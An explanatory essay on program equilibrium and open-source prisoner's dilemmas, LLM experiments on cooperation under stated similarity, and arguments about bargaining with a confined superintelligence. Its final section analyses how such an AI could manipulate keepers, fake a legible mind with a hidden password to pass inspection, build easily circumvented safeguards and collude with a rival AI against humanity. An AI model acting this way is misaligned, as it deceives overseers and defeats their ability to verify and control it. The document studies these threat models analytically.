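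## Programs that read each other's source code

Two computer programs that read each other's source code can sometimes prove how their choices are connected, rather than estimate it, and can cooperate as a result.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's code and outputs "cooperate" (C) or "defect" (D). The game has only one round, so neither player can punish the other later. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

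The simplest program that manages to cooperate here does so if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that two copies of it form a "program equilibrium", a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. The arrangement is fragile because adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy behaves.

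### Four programs

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted programs that respond to what an opponent does, however its programmer wrote it. They studied these four:

- **CooperateBot** always cooperates.
- **DefectBot** always defects.
- **FairBot** cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects.
- **PrudentBot** cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

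The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both searches for a proof to fail. The mathematician Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

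Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □ means "there is a proof that".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A.
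2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can easily get a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs then cooperate, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Reading the two programs is enough to prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem "A and B" has a proof.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led an agent to take the smaller bill. Here it doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBots defect only when they find no proof of cooperation, and a proof of defection wouldn't make them defect.

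The argument doesn't rely on the fact that the two programs do the same thing for the same reason. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems share a core strong enough for the argument.

The table shows what each program does against each of the others, with the act of the program on the left given first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
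|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If each of the four programs plays one game against every program, including a copy of itself, CooperateBot gets 4 points, DefectBot 6, FairBot 7 and PrudentBot 8.

### Why PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot

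PrudentBot gains its extra point by defecting against CooperateBot, which fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. CooperateBot is like the rock with "cooperate" written on it, so PrudentBot has nothing to gain by cooperating in return.

Barasz and colleagues answer those who find this unkind with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might start a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends. They add that she might have a reason to negotiate if the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

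PrudentBot tells FairBot and CooperateBot apart by checking how they treat a third party. A program that looked only at how opponents treat it would have to treat the two alike, because both would provably cooperate with it.

PrudentBot's second test needs slightly stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that a false statement has no proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. PrudentBot therefore runs the test with an added axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, it wouldn't cooperate even with a copy of itself.

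PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 and PrudentBot gets 1. For any program, someone could write an opponent that punishes it, much as Skalse did for decision theories. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they have no formal way to rule it out.

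### What the proof needs

The FairBots' cooperation depends on several things that are easy to take for granted:

- Each program receives the code that the other will actually run.
- Each can prove how the other will behave. Against a friendly program with hopelessly tangled code, FairBot finds no proof and defects.
- Each acts on the proof once it finds one. If a program could find the proof and then reconsider, nobody could prove that it would cooperate, and the argument would fail at its first step.

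The programs don't need to affect each other while they decide. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can change the other, so a CDT agent in a FairBot's place would print "defect". But no program can exploit a FairBot by defecting, because a FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it.

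The players who submit the programs don't need LDT to reach this result, though it looks like a victory for the theory. A player's choice of program causally affects what her opponent reads, so even a CDT agent has good reason to submit FairBot if she expects to face another FairBot. LDT and CDT differ only on what an agent should do if it can still choose after the other side has read its code.

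Exchanging code is also a form of contact. Distant agents would have to work out each other's programs without seeing them.

### Limited time to think

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no physical computer can do. Critch gave it a limit of k characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem that still applies. With □ₙ meaning "there is a proof of at most n characters that", it says:

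If the system proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then for some threshold K it proves p(k) for every k > K.

Here p(k) is a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". The allowed length f(k) has to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of k. This is enough because the length of a proof about a particular k depends mainly on the number of digits in k, which grows only with the logarithm of k. A limit of k characters is therefore more than enough once k is large. Critch also showed that differently written programs with different limits cooperate, provided that both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof.

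The theorem doesn't specify what counts as large enough. Searching through every possible text in alphabetical order would also take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out that programs could try likely proofs first. If the first text on the list were the proof that FairBots cooperate, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second.

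### Programs that behave unexpectedly

Critch and colleagues also studied FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CUPODs with large limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt. Essentially the same argument shows that FairBots cooperate. A proof of mutual defection would make both CUPODs defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Two agents that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could therefore stop cooperating once they do. Reading the other side's code helps only if both sides use what they read in the right way.

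The result of a match between FairBot and CUPOD was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. In their system, the swap also turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite acts when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

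Even specialists make mistakes about such programs. Critch and colleagues described one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everybody. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because the "if" part would be false. The program would then find a proof of the conditional and defect. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that the program does defect, much as in the $5 bill example.

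They also built a PrudentBot that searches only for proofs of limited length, but they couldn't establish whether it cooperates with FairBot or with a copy of itself when all the programs have the same limit of k characters. PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for proofs within that limit finds nothing when the opponent is DefectBot. That proof might need more than k characters, and whether it does depends on an open problem in logic. If the proof is too long, PrudentBot defects in both matches. The natural remedy is a larger limit for this test, and Barasz and colleagues expected limited versions of their programs to work with the right settings.

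### When several bargains are possible

Programs that can cooperate may still defect. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only her own program. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria among eight programs, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. These fall into three groups, one in which everybody cooperates, one in which nobody does, and one in between. In the intermediate equilibrium, players choose their programs at random, both cooperate in 11 of 18 games, and each gets 1.5 on average.

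They then simulated populations in which successful programs spread. Every population ended in full cooperation, or about 96% of them if the open problem about proof lengths turns out the other way. This suggests that cooperation isn't hard to reach when programs can compete many times and the unsuccessful ones die out, but two distant agents making a single deal don't go through that process.

The prisoner's dilemma is also unusually simple because it has only one outcome that both sides would naturally aim for. Suppose instead that two programs must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. Each agrees only if it can prove that it will get $60 and the other will accept $40. Even if they understand each other perfectly, they will not reach a deal. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods turn many games into bargaining problems of this kind without solving them. They expect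 more trouble when three programs must divide a prize by majority vote.

### From proof to prediction

Critch and colleagues show that the programs can behave randomly and still cooperate. For example, a program might cooperate with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%. But the program still needs a proof about its opponent's probability of cooperating, and real agents rarely have proofs about each other.

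A program can also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. With ε at 1%, a chain of such simulations ends after about 100 runs on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier one copies it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why this fails with three players. Each program that doesn't cooperate outright then has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε at 1%, that is 1.98, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

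Both methods require the opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible code. Each program cooperates if enough of that probability falls on programs it would cooperate with. In one set of simulations, the threshold was 80%. When the programs' information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every population reached it. With a threshold of 100%, programs cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

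Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of information are useless. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but acts differently. Then the stable outcomes are the same as those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection (leaving aside players who choose programs at random). If both programs were cooperating, either player could replace hers with one that defects. Her opponent would see nothing new and still cooperate, and she would get 3 instead of 2.

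This is a serious problem for distant agents because an AI on Earth could decide to cheat without changing anything that a mind in another galaxy can observe. The distant mind would have to predict the cheating from general knowledge of how such AIs arise and think. An LDT agent might object that the theorem lets one player change her program while the other's stays the same, which is impossible if both are exact copies making the same choice. That objection is fair for exact copies, but applying it to other agents requires independent evidence that their choices depend on each other.

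*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how agents could learn about such similarities without seeing any code. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so what they learn about themselves also informs their predictions of others. If the true description of their world is among their initial hypotheses, their predictions become accurate with experience. They can then cooperate with agents that resemble them, even though they reason as EDT recommends. But this learning requires observations, and a distant agent provides none. Our beliefs about how closely it resembles us would have to come from minds we can observe and from our initial assumptions.

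### Language models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand strategies written as code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs, which people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced nearly every name in the code.

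That might be accurate enough to support cooperation. As with the imperfect copy earlier, cooperating is worthwhile if the opponent's act matches the player's more than 75% of the time. But these 239 programs weren't written to fool anyone, whereas a player who can gain by looking cooperative has a reason to write misleading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple rules that respond to an opponent's past moves, so their cooperation seems to have depended more on repeated play than on reading code.

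Language models can also write the proofs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. These proofs concern programs only a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

### Superintelligences and humans

Yudkowsky, one of the six people behind the 2014 result, returned to it with Soares in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that two superintelligent AIs could make binding deals by examining each other's minds to check how the other would decide. They don't expect the AIs to use formal proofs, which they treat as a simple model of more general reasoning.

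Barasz and colleagues were more cautious in their 2014 paper. To the question of whether its results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, they answered, "In a word, no, not yet." They noted that the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require enormous computations. Superintelligences might manage the computations, but each would still have to verify that the code it saw was the code the other would run. To get around this, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust, and hand over power to it in small steps, but this would work only for AIs that can meet.

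They say humans cannot make such deals with a superintelligence, because we can't read an AI's mind well enough to verify what it would do. They also reject running the AI through a theorem prover, because they know of no provable theorem about an AI in an unpredictable world that would imply the AI was good for everyone.

This seems right for any deal that relies on FairBot's method, which requires each side to verify the other. An AI's ability to predict humans doesn't make up for our inability to predict the AI. If we cooperate regardless of what the AI will do, we are in CooperateBot's position, and an AI that reasons like PrudentBot has no reason to give us anything in return.

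## Language models told how similar they are to their partner

Today's language models can't prove what another model will do, but they often have reason to expect a partner to decide as they do. Many AI agents run on the same model, and the others were trained on much the same text. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate when told how similar their partner is to them.

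Each model played a single prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. In the prompt, Kundu and colleagues labelled the two acts A0 and A1 and told the model to maximise its own points. They also told it that its partner's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and that the partner could see this too. The model replied with a probability for each act. They varied X from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten replies at each value.

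The prompt had to define similarity as how alike the two agents "reason and come to conclusions", because models interpreted an earlier version in different ways. That version said only that the model was X% similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean similar style or values, some took it as the chance that the two answers would match, and others as the chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution.

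### Results for nine models

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. The ninth, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose more or less at random whatever the score.

Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

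The models' written reasoning helps to explain the last two results. GPT argued that A1 gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so both players will choose it. Haiku sometimes argued this way too. At 100% similarity, it reasoned that its partner would also notice that A1 was better, so both would defect. An LDT agent would object that this argument assumes what the shared reasoning will conclude before comparing the possible conclusions. But the argument is self-consistent, and its prediction of mutual defection looks safer the more alike the players are.

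Kindness doesn't seem to explain why the models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons given in the replies. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of replies.

### The similarity equilibrium

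In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Kundu and colleagues drop the assumption that the others keep theirs. If a player considers switching from strategy s to strategy t, she expects her partner to make the same switch with probability b and to stay with s otherwise. Two players who both use s are in a "similarity equilibrium" if, for every alternative t,

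u(s, s) ≥ u(t, b·t + (1 − b)·s)

Here u is the player's expected payoff, with her own strategy listed first. The expression after the comma describes a partner who plays t with probability b and s otherwise. When b is 0, the test defines an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies, and the strategies that pass are those that give the highest payoff when both players use them.

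Suppose both players are cooperating and getting 2. If one considers defecting, she expects her partner to defect too with probability b, which would give her 1, and to keep cooperating otherwise, which would give her 3. Defecting is therefore worth

b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b

If both players are cooperating and getting 2, switching to defection is worth 3 − 2b, where b is their similarity. This is no better than 2 once b reaches one half, so mutual cooperation is then stable. If both are defecting and getting 1, switching to cooperation is worth 2b, which is an improvement if b is above one half. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium above 50% similarity, and mutual defection is the only one below it.

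This result agrees with the earlier threshold of 75% for an imperfect copy, because that copy did the opposite whenever it failed to match the agent. With a 75% chance of a match, it cooperated 75% of the time with a cooperator and 25% of the time with a defector, a gap of 50 percentage points. On these payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and her partner's cooperation raises it by 2. She gains from cooperating only if it raises the chance that her partner cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. Most of the language models assumed that a partner that failed to match would defect, and a few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did.

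Some of the models followed the theory closely. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it didn't noticeably change what the models did. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 each lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly all the time once the similarity score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply when set to reason for longer. Models responding only to the friendly sound of "similar" would not be expected to adjust to the payoffs like this.

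Other results fit less well. "30% different" should mean the same as "70% similar", but Haiku defected at every score when the prompt used "different", and Gemma defected unless the difference was 0%. Kundu and colleagues also tried a game in which each of three players could put 1 unit into a pot, which grew by half before the players shared it equally. The threshold in this game is still 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku never contributed.

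In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. When told that its partner was 0% similar, Gemma always drove straight on, which makes sense only if a completely different partner can be relied on to swerve. In the theory, however, zero similarity means that the partner chooses independently of the agent, so it might drive straight on too.

Kundu and colleagues use the equilibrium to describe how models behave. They leave open whether a rational agent should reason this way, since a CDT agent would not.

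### Scores based on coin flips

In these first experiments, the prompt gave the score only as a number. Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models that the score came from a particular set of questions both agents had answered. The sets included expert-level exam questions, Newcomb-like problems, and a career survey that asked how much the agent would like to drive a bus. The prompt also included an instruction to think hard about how relevant the questions were. The choice of questions made little difference, although Haiku now kept cooperating at high scores.

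Two of the sets were controls that had nothing to do with the agents. In one, an outside process ignored the agents' own output and flipped a coin 100 times for each agent, and the score was the percentage of flips that matched. Gemini and Haiku still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such scores as noise, and even then, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

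The chance of a perfect match over 100 fair flips is about one in 10³⁰, so an agent might reasonably suspect something was wrong with the coins. But it would still know nothing about how its partner makes decisions. Neither EDT nor LDT gives it a reason to cooperate, since its choice is not evidence about its partner's and the two choices don't depend on a common computation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated with even less information, when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

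### Similarity judged from a partner's reasoning

To get real scores, Kundu and colleagues had the five models answer 150 questions from each of four sets and calculated how often each pair gave the same answer. They also had each model read another's answers and explanations and rate how similar it was to that model. They didn't show the model its own answers or tell it what the rating was for.

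The scores were all between 62% and 99%, except for the calculated agreement on the expert exam, where the models often gave different answers. They still rated one another as very similar on that exam. The ratings dropped when the models saw only the answers, but stayed high when they saw only the explanations. A likely reason is that language models explain their answers in much the same style, whatever they conclude.

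The models then played the prisoner's dilemma using these scores. With the calculated agreement on the exam, they almost always defected and got 1.02 on average. Their own ratings from the same exam made the same partners seem more alike, and with those ratings the models got 1.62.

Players given similarity scores based on moral dilemmas and personality questions also cooperated a good deal, and gained about 72% of what they could have gained by always cooperating. This makes similarity scores look promising to people who design systems of many agents, but a model that cooperates because it rates GPT 5.4 mini as similar to itself will get 0, since that model defects whatever the similarity score. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes the study as part of a programme to compare arrangements that help AI agents cooperate.

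Accurate agreement rates wouldn't solve the problem either, because matching answers don't show that one agent's choice depends on the other's. Two models may disagree about a hard math problem and still make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, or agree on every moral question but make different choices there.

The cooperating models often did the arithmetic correctly, but they took the dependence between their choice and their partner's for granted. This assumption is most reasonable for two copies of a model with the same instructions and surrounding software. Even then, the copies can give different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random.

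*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. Some models seemed to favour copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own. EDT and LDT would both recommend this, because neither attaches importance to whether the partner is "oneself". The same instruction to be rational also pushed different families of models in opposite directions.

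In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents infer their similarity to their partner from records of earlier games, instead of giving them a score. The records showed games either with the partner or with opponents that both had faced. Agents that planned optimally settled consistently on cooperation, which Meulemans and colleagues explain with the self-predicting agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A record of the partner's behaviour is a much better basis for judging similarity than an unexplained percentage, but it can't show directly what the partner would have done if the agent had chosen differently.

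### What models think of the theories

Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. Some questions test whether a model knows what each theory recommends, and others ask what the model itself would do. A 2025 study by Caspar Oesterheld and others found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT. Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the trend again in another evaluation.

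Emery Cooper, who worked on the 2025 study, looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so the model departed from both theories. A high EDT score may therefore show only that a model rejects CDT.

Cooper set aside some other questions on which a model can give the "CDT" answer without agreeing with CDT. One, quoted in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, is whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program she has written will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counted as the CDT answer, although a supporter of EDT could easily say the same.

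Training can also push a model towards CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. This may be because defecting earns an extra point against any given move by the twin, and the training rewards that advantage. A more capable model won't necessarily favour EDT or LDT, because its developers may have trained it, even unintentionally, to reason causally.

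### From a test partner to a distant one

In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt told the model that its partner existed, what both could gain, and that both could see the similarity score. An AI considering a deal with an unreachable civilisation in another galaxy would have to work all this out for itself, because it couldn't give the civilisation a questionnaire or study its past behaviour.

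The AI could try to imagine how the other side reasons. But models already overrate their similarity to others after reading explanations those others wrote, so an explanation the AI wrote itself on a stranger's behalf would be even less reliable evidence of similarity.

Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use false similarity scores to manipulate AI agents. But they also note that future models may examine the basis of such scores more critically, and DeepSeek and Gemma already discounted most of the coin-flip scores. A misaligned AI capable of threatening humanity would probably be harder to fool into believing that it closely resembles a civilisation that wants humans spared.

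There is also a theoretical reason to expect some similarity before seeing any evidence. The idealised agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* initially give more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe is shorter to describe if its inhabitants share parts of their programs, so these agents always start out expecting some resemblance to others. But the proof shows only that the expected resemblance is greater than zero, and a trade may require far more.

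## A confined AI that promises half the universe

In 2022, Soares argued against the idea that agents following LDT would be kind to one another, and perhaps to us. Many people who have heard of LDT expect this, and some have suggested that it would lead even a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a misaligned AI, to leave humanity a few stars. In Soares's main case, the AI is nearby, locked in a computer by the people who bargain with it. But it would not have to keep its side of the bargain until long after its release, when those people could no longer inspect or punish it.

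The AI values only the number of paperclips. Its keepers offer to release it if it will later spend half the universe on things humans value. ("The universe" here means the part a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.) If they keep it locked up, it gets nothing, so both sides seem to gain from the deal.

Soares doubts that it would come to a deal. He expects a superintelligent AI to hack or manipulate its keepers, or some bureaucratic process to release it because a competitor is close behind. If people would release the AI regardless of its plans, it has no reason to give them anything, just as an LDT agent owes nothing to Omicron for filling both boxes. For the sake of argument, he then supposes that nobody can manipulate the keepers and that the choice really is theirs.

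### Releasing it on a hunch

The bargain resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with humanity as the driver. A CDT agent would never keep its promise once it was free, so LDT at least makes the deal possible. But the driver in that problem could tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker would pay, while the AI's keepers would have to predict the behavior of a mind they barely understand.

Suppose they look through the AI's code, find much of it confusing, and decide that the AI seems to follow LDT. They put the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. A 50% chance of half the universe is worth 25% of the universe in expectation, which is more than they expect from the next misaligned AI that somebody builds, so they let it out.

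Much later, the AI has finished expanding and has to decide what to do with everything it controls. It considers whether its keepers would have acted differently if it were going to betray them. They would not have, because they would have made the same guess about any AI that looked the same to them, so the AI turns everything into paperclips.

Let h be the chance that the keepers release an AI that will keep its promise, and b the chance that they release one that will break it. If a universe full of paperclips counts as 1, keeping the promise is worth h × ½ to the AI and breaking it is worth b × 1. Keeping it is better only if h is more than twice b. When the keepers act on a hunch, h and b are equal, so breaking the promise yields twice as many paperclips. The keepers were therefore wrong to put the chance that the AI would keep its promise at 50%, since any competent paperclip maximiser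 would betray people who decide this way.

Inspectors could meet the condition that h be more than twice b by releasing every honest AI and catching only 60% of the traitors. But they would need that success rate against this particular AI, which may be much cleverer than they are and has half a universe to gain by fooling them. If it has studied their test, the test might never catch it, even if it catches 60% of ordinary traitors.

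### Why the AI doesn't just prove its honesty

Even a brilliant AI could miss out on a deal that benefits both sides. If its keepers would release only an AI whose honesty they could verify, it would have good reason to make its mind easy for them to understand, or "legible". Soares agrees, but points out that it would have an even better reason to make its mind only look legible while planning to betray them, because it would then be released and could keep everything. The keepers can't learn much from its arguments, because a traitor could make the same ones.

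In his example, the AI adds a few obscure parts to its mind and hides a password in them, say "potato". Its policy is to cooperate with anyone who understands it well enough to find the password. An alien superintelligence reads the code, finds the word and gets the AI's cooperation. The human keepers understand most of the mind, but not these parts, and decide that the odds are good enough. The AI then betrays them and can still trade with the aliens. PrudentBot similarly cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot.

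The keepers could defeat this trick by refusing to release any AI with parts they don't understand. If the AI is a large neural network, this might mean never releasing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a more familiar example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. A working used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and a broken one is worth nothing. A salesman who knows which kind he has offers her a car for $8,000 and insists that it works, but she can't tell whether it does. If the chance that it works were fixed, she should buy whenever that chance was above 80%. But most salesmen in this market are smarter than she is, and they bring out the broken cars as soon as they see that she can't tell the difference. She has to learn to recognise a working car, and she gains nothing by collecting more promises or persuading herself that she has no other option.

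Dishonest salesmen also make it harder for honest ones to sell their cars. Similarly, an AI that would keep its word may lose the deal because humans can't tell it from one that wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would probably be in between, like a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

### Promises made by a young AI

The keepers might try to make the deal earlier, while the AI is still weak enough to shut down. The supplement considers a laboratory whose AI isn't yet superintelligent. A reckless rival is two months away from building another AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory and its AI both badly want an agreement in which the laboratory lets the AI become superintelligent and the AI then shares the universe.

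Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the young AI can't bind the superintelligence it will become. It might promise sincerely and be wrong about how it will think later. They compare it to a four-year-old, since few adults would feel obliged to keep promises they made at that age, but they warn against taking the analogy too far. Even if the AI could bind itself, the humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or a mistake. The AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to check the tools. It could also help them build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design good ones could design them to be easy to get around later.

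They also don't expect the superintelligence to keep the promise out of honour, because they see little reason for AI training to produce the human dislike of cheating. Humans evolved that dislike because they dealt with the same people repeatedly, and a simple instinct was easier for evolution to produce than a careful calculation about reputation. Even among humans, the instinct often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. Some rulers, however, have rewarded foreign supporters generously after winning power.

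An LDT agent has no special reason to keep promises. The hitchhiker pays because the driver correctly predicted what she would do in the city, and she would have the same reason to pay if she had promised nothing. A superintelligence would likewise have a reason to hand over half the universe if people had released its earlier self only because they correctly predicted that it would. It wouldn't matter how early in its development the AI had made the promise. But bargaining early requires people to predict a mind that doesn't exist yet, which is probably harder than predicting one that does.

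### Rivals, shares and the meaning of "good"

Keepers who could read the AI's mind would still face competition from other AIs. Suppose that the keepers of the paperclip maximiser demand half the universe for releasing it, while a second laboratory is about to release a staple maximiser. One commenter on Soares's argument described a deal between the two AIs that would leave humanity with nothing. The paperclip maximiser refuses the keepers' offer and stays locked up, which lets the staple maximiser take over. In return, the staple maximiser makes three quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs gain, because without the deal the paperclip maximiser would get half the universe and the staple maximiser would get nothing. The AIs could make this deal without any contact if each could predict the other well enough.

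The second AI can outbid the keepers whatever share they ask for, as long as it can reach nearly as much of the universe as the first. Humans would have more bargaining power if the second AI were far behind, because the first would then lose more by waiting. They would also have to see exactly what share the AI was going to give them and refuse if it was too small, since otherwise the AI could promise them half the universe and give them only a thousandth.

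The keepers also have to specify what they want. Soares imagines that humans want only diamonds and ask for half the universe in diamonds. When the AI asks what that means, they define a diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern, and the AI replies that this still leaves a great deal open. Describing a good future would be far harder. If the keepers trained the AI on examples that people had labelled good or bad, some labels would be wrong, and the AI might learn to produce whatever people would label good, including things that only look good.

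A commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what we meant, probably better than we do. This is surely right, and today's language models already handle vague requests in English well. Others replied that the AI's preferences would come from the labels it received, whatever it knew about the intentions behind them. The more serious difficulty for the bargain is checking that the AI has committed to what we meant and not to something similar but worthless, since it can understand perfectly what we meant without being committed to it.

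Soares concludes that anyone able to verify such a deal wouldn't need it. Suppose people could read a superintelligence's mind well enough to see that it would keep a bargain and that the bargain was good for them. They could leave the AI switched off unless it agreed to write the code for a second AI that they could verify would spend 99.9% of the universe on what humanity would want after careful reflection and 0.1% on paperclips. The first AI might agree, since it would otherwise get nothing. If it refused, they could store it and try another. The second AI would be safe to release because of what its code did, so people wouldn't need a logical bargain.

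This plan also answers the objection that checking a design is easier than inventing one, since the confined AI in Soares's example does the inventing for people. However, Soares isn't sure whether people could learn to read an alien mind this well without already knowing enough to build an aligned AI themselves.

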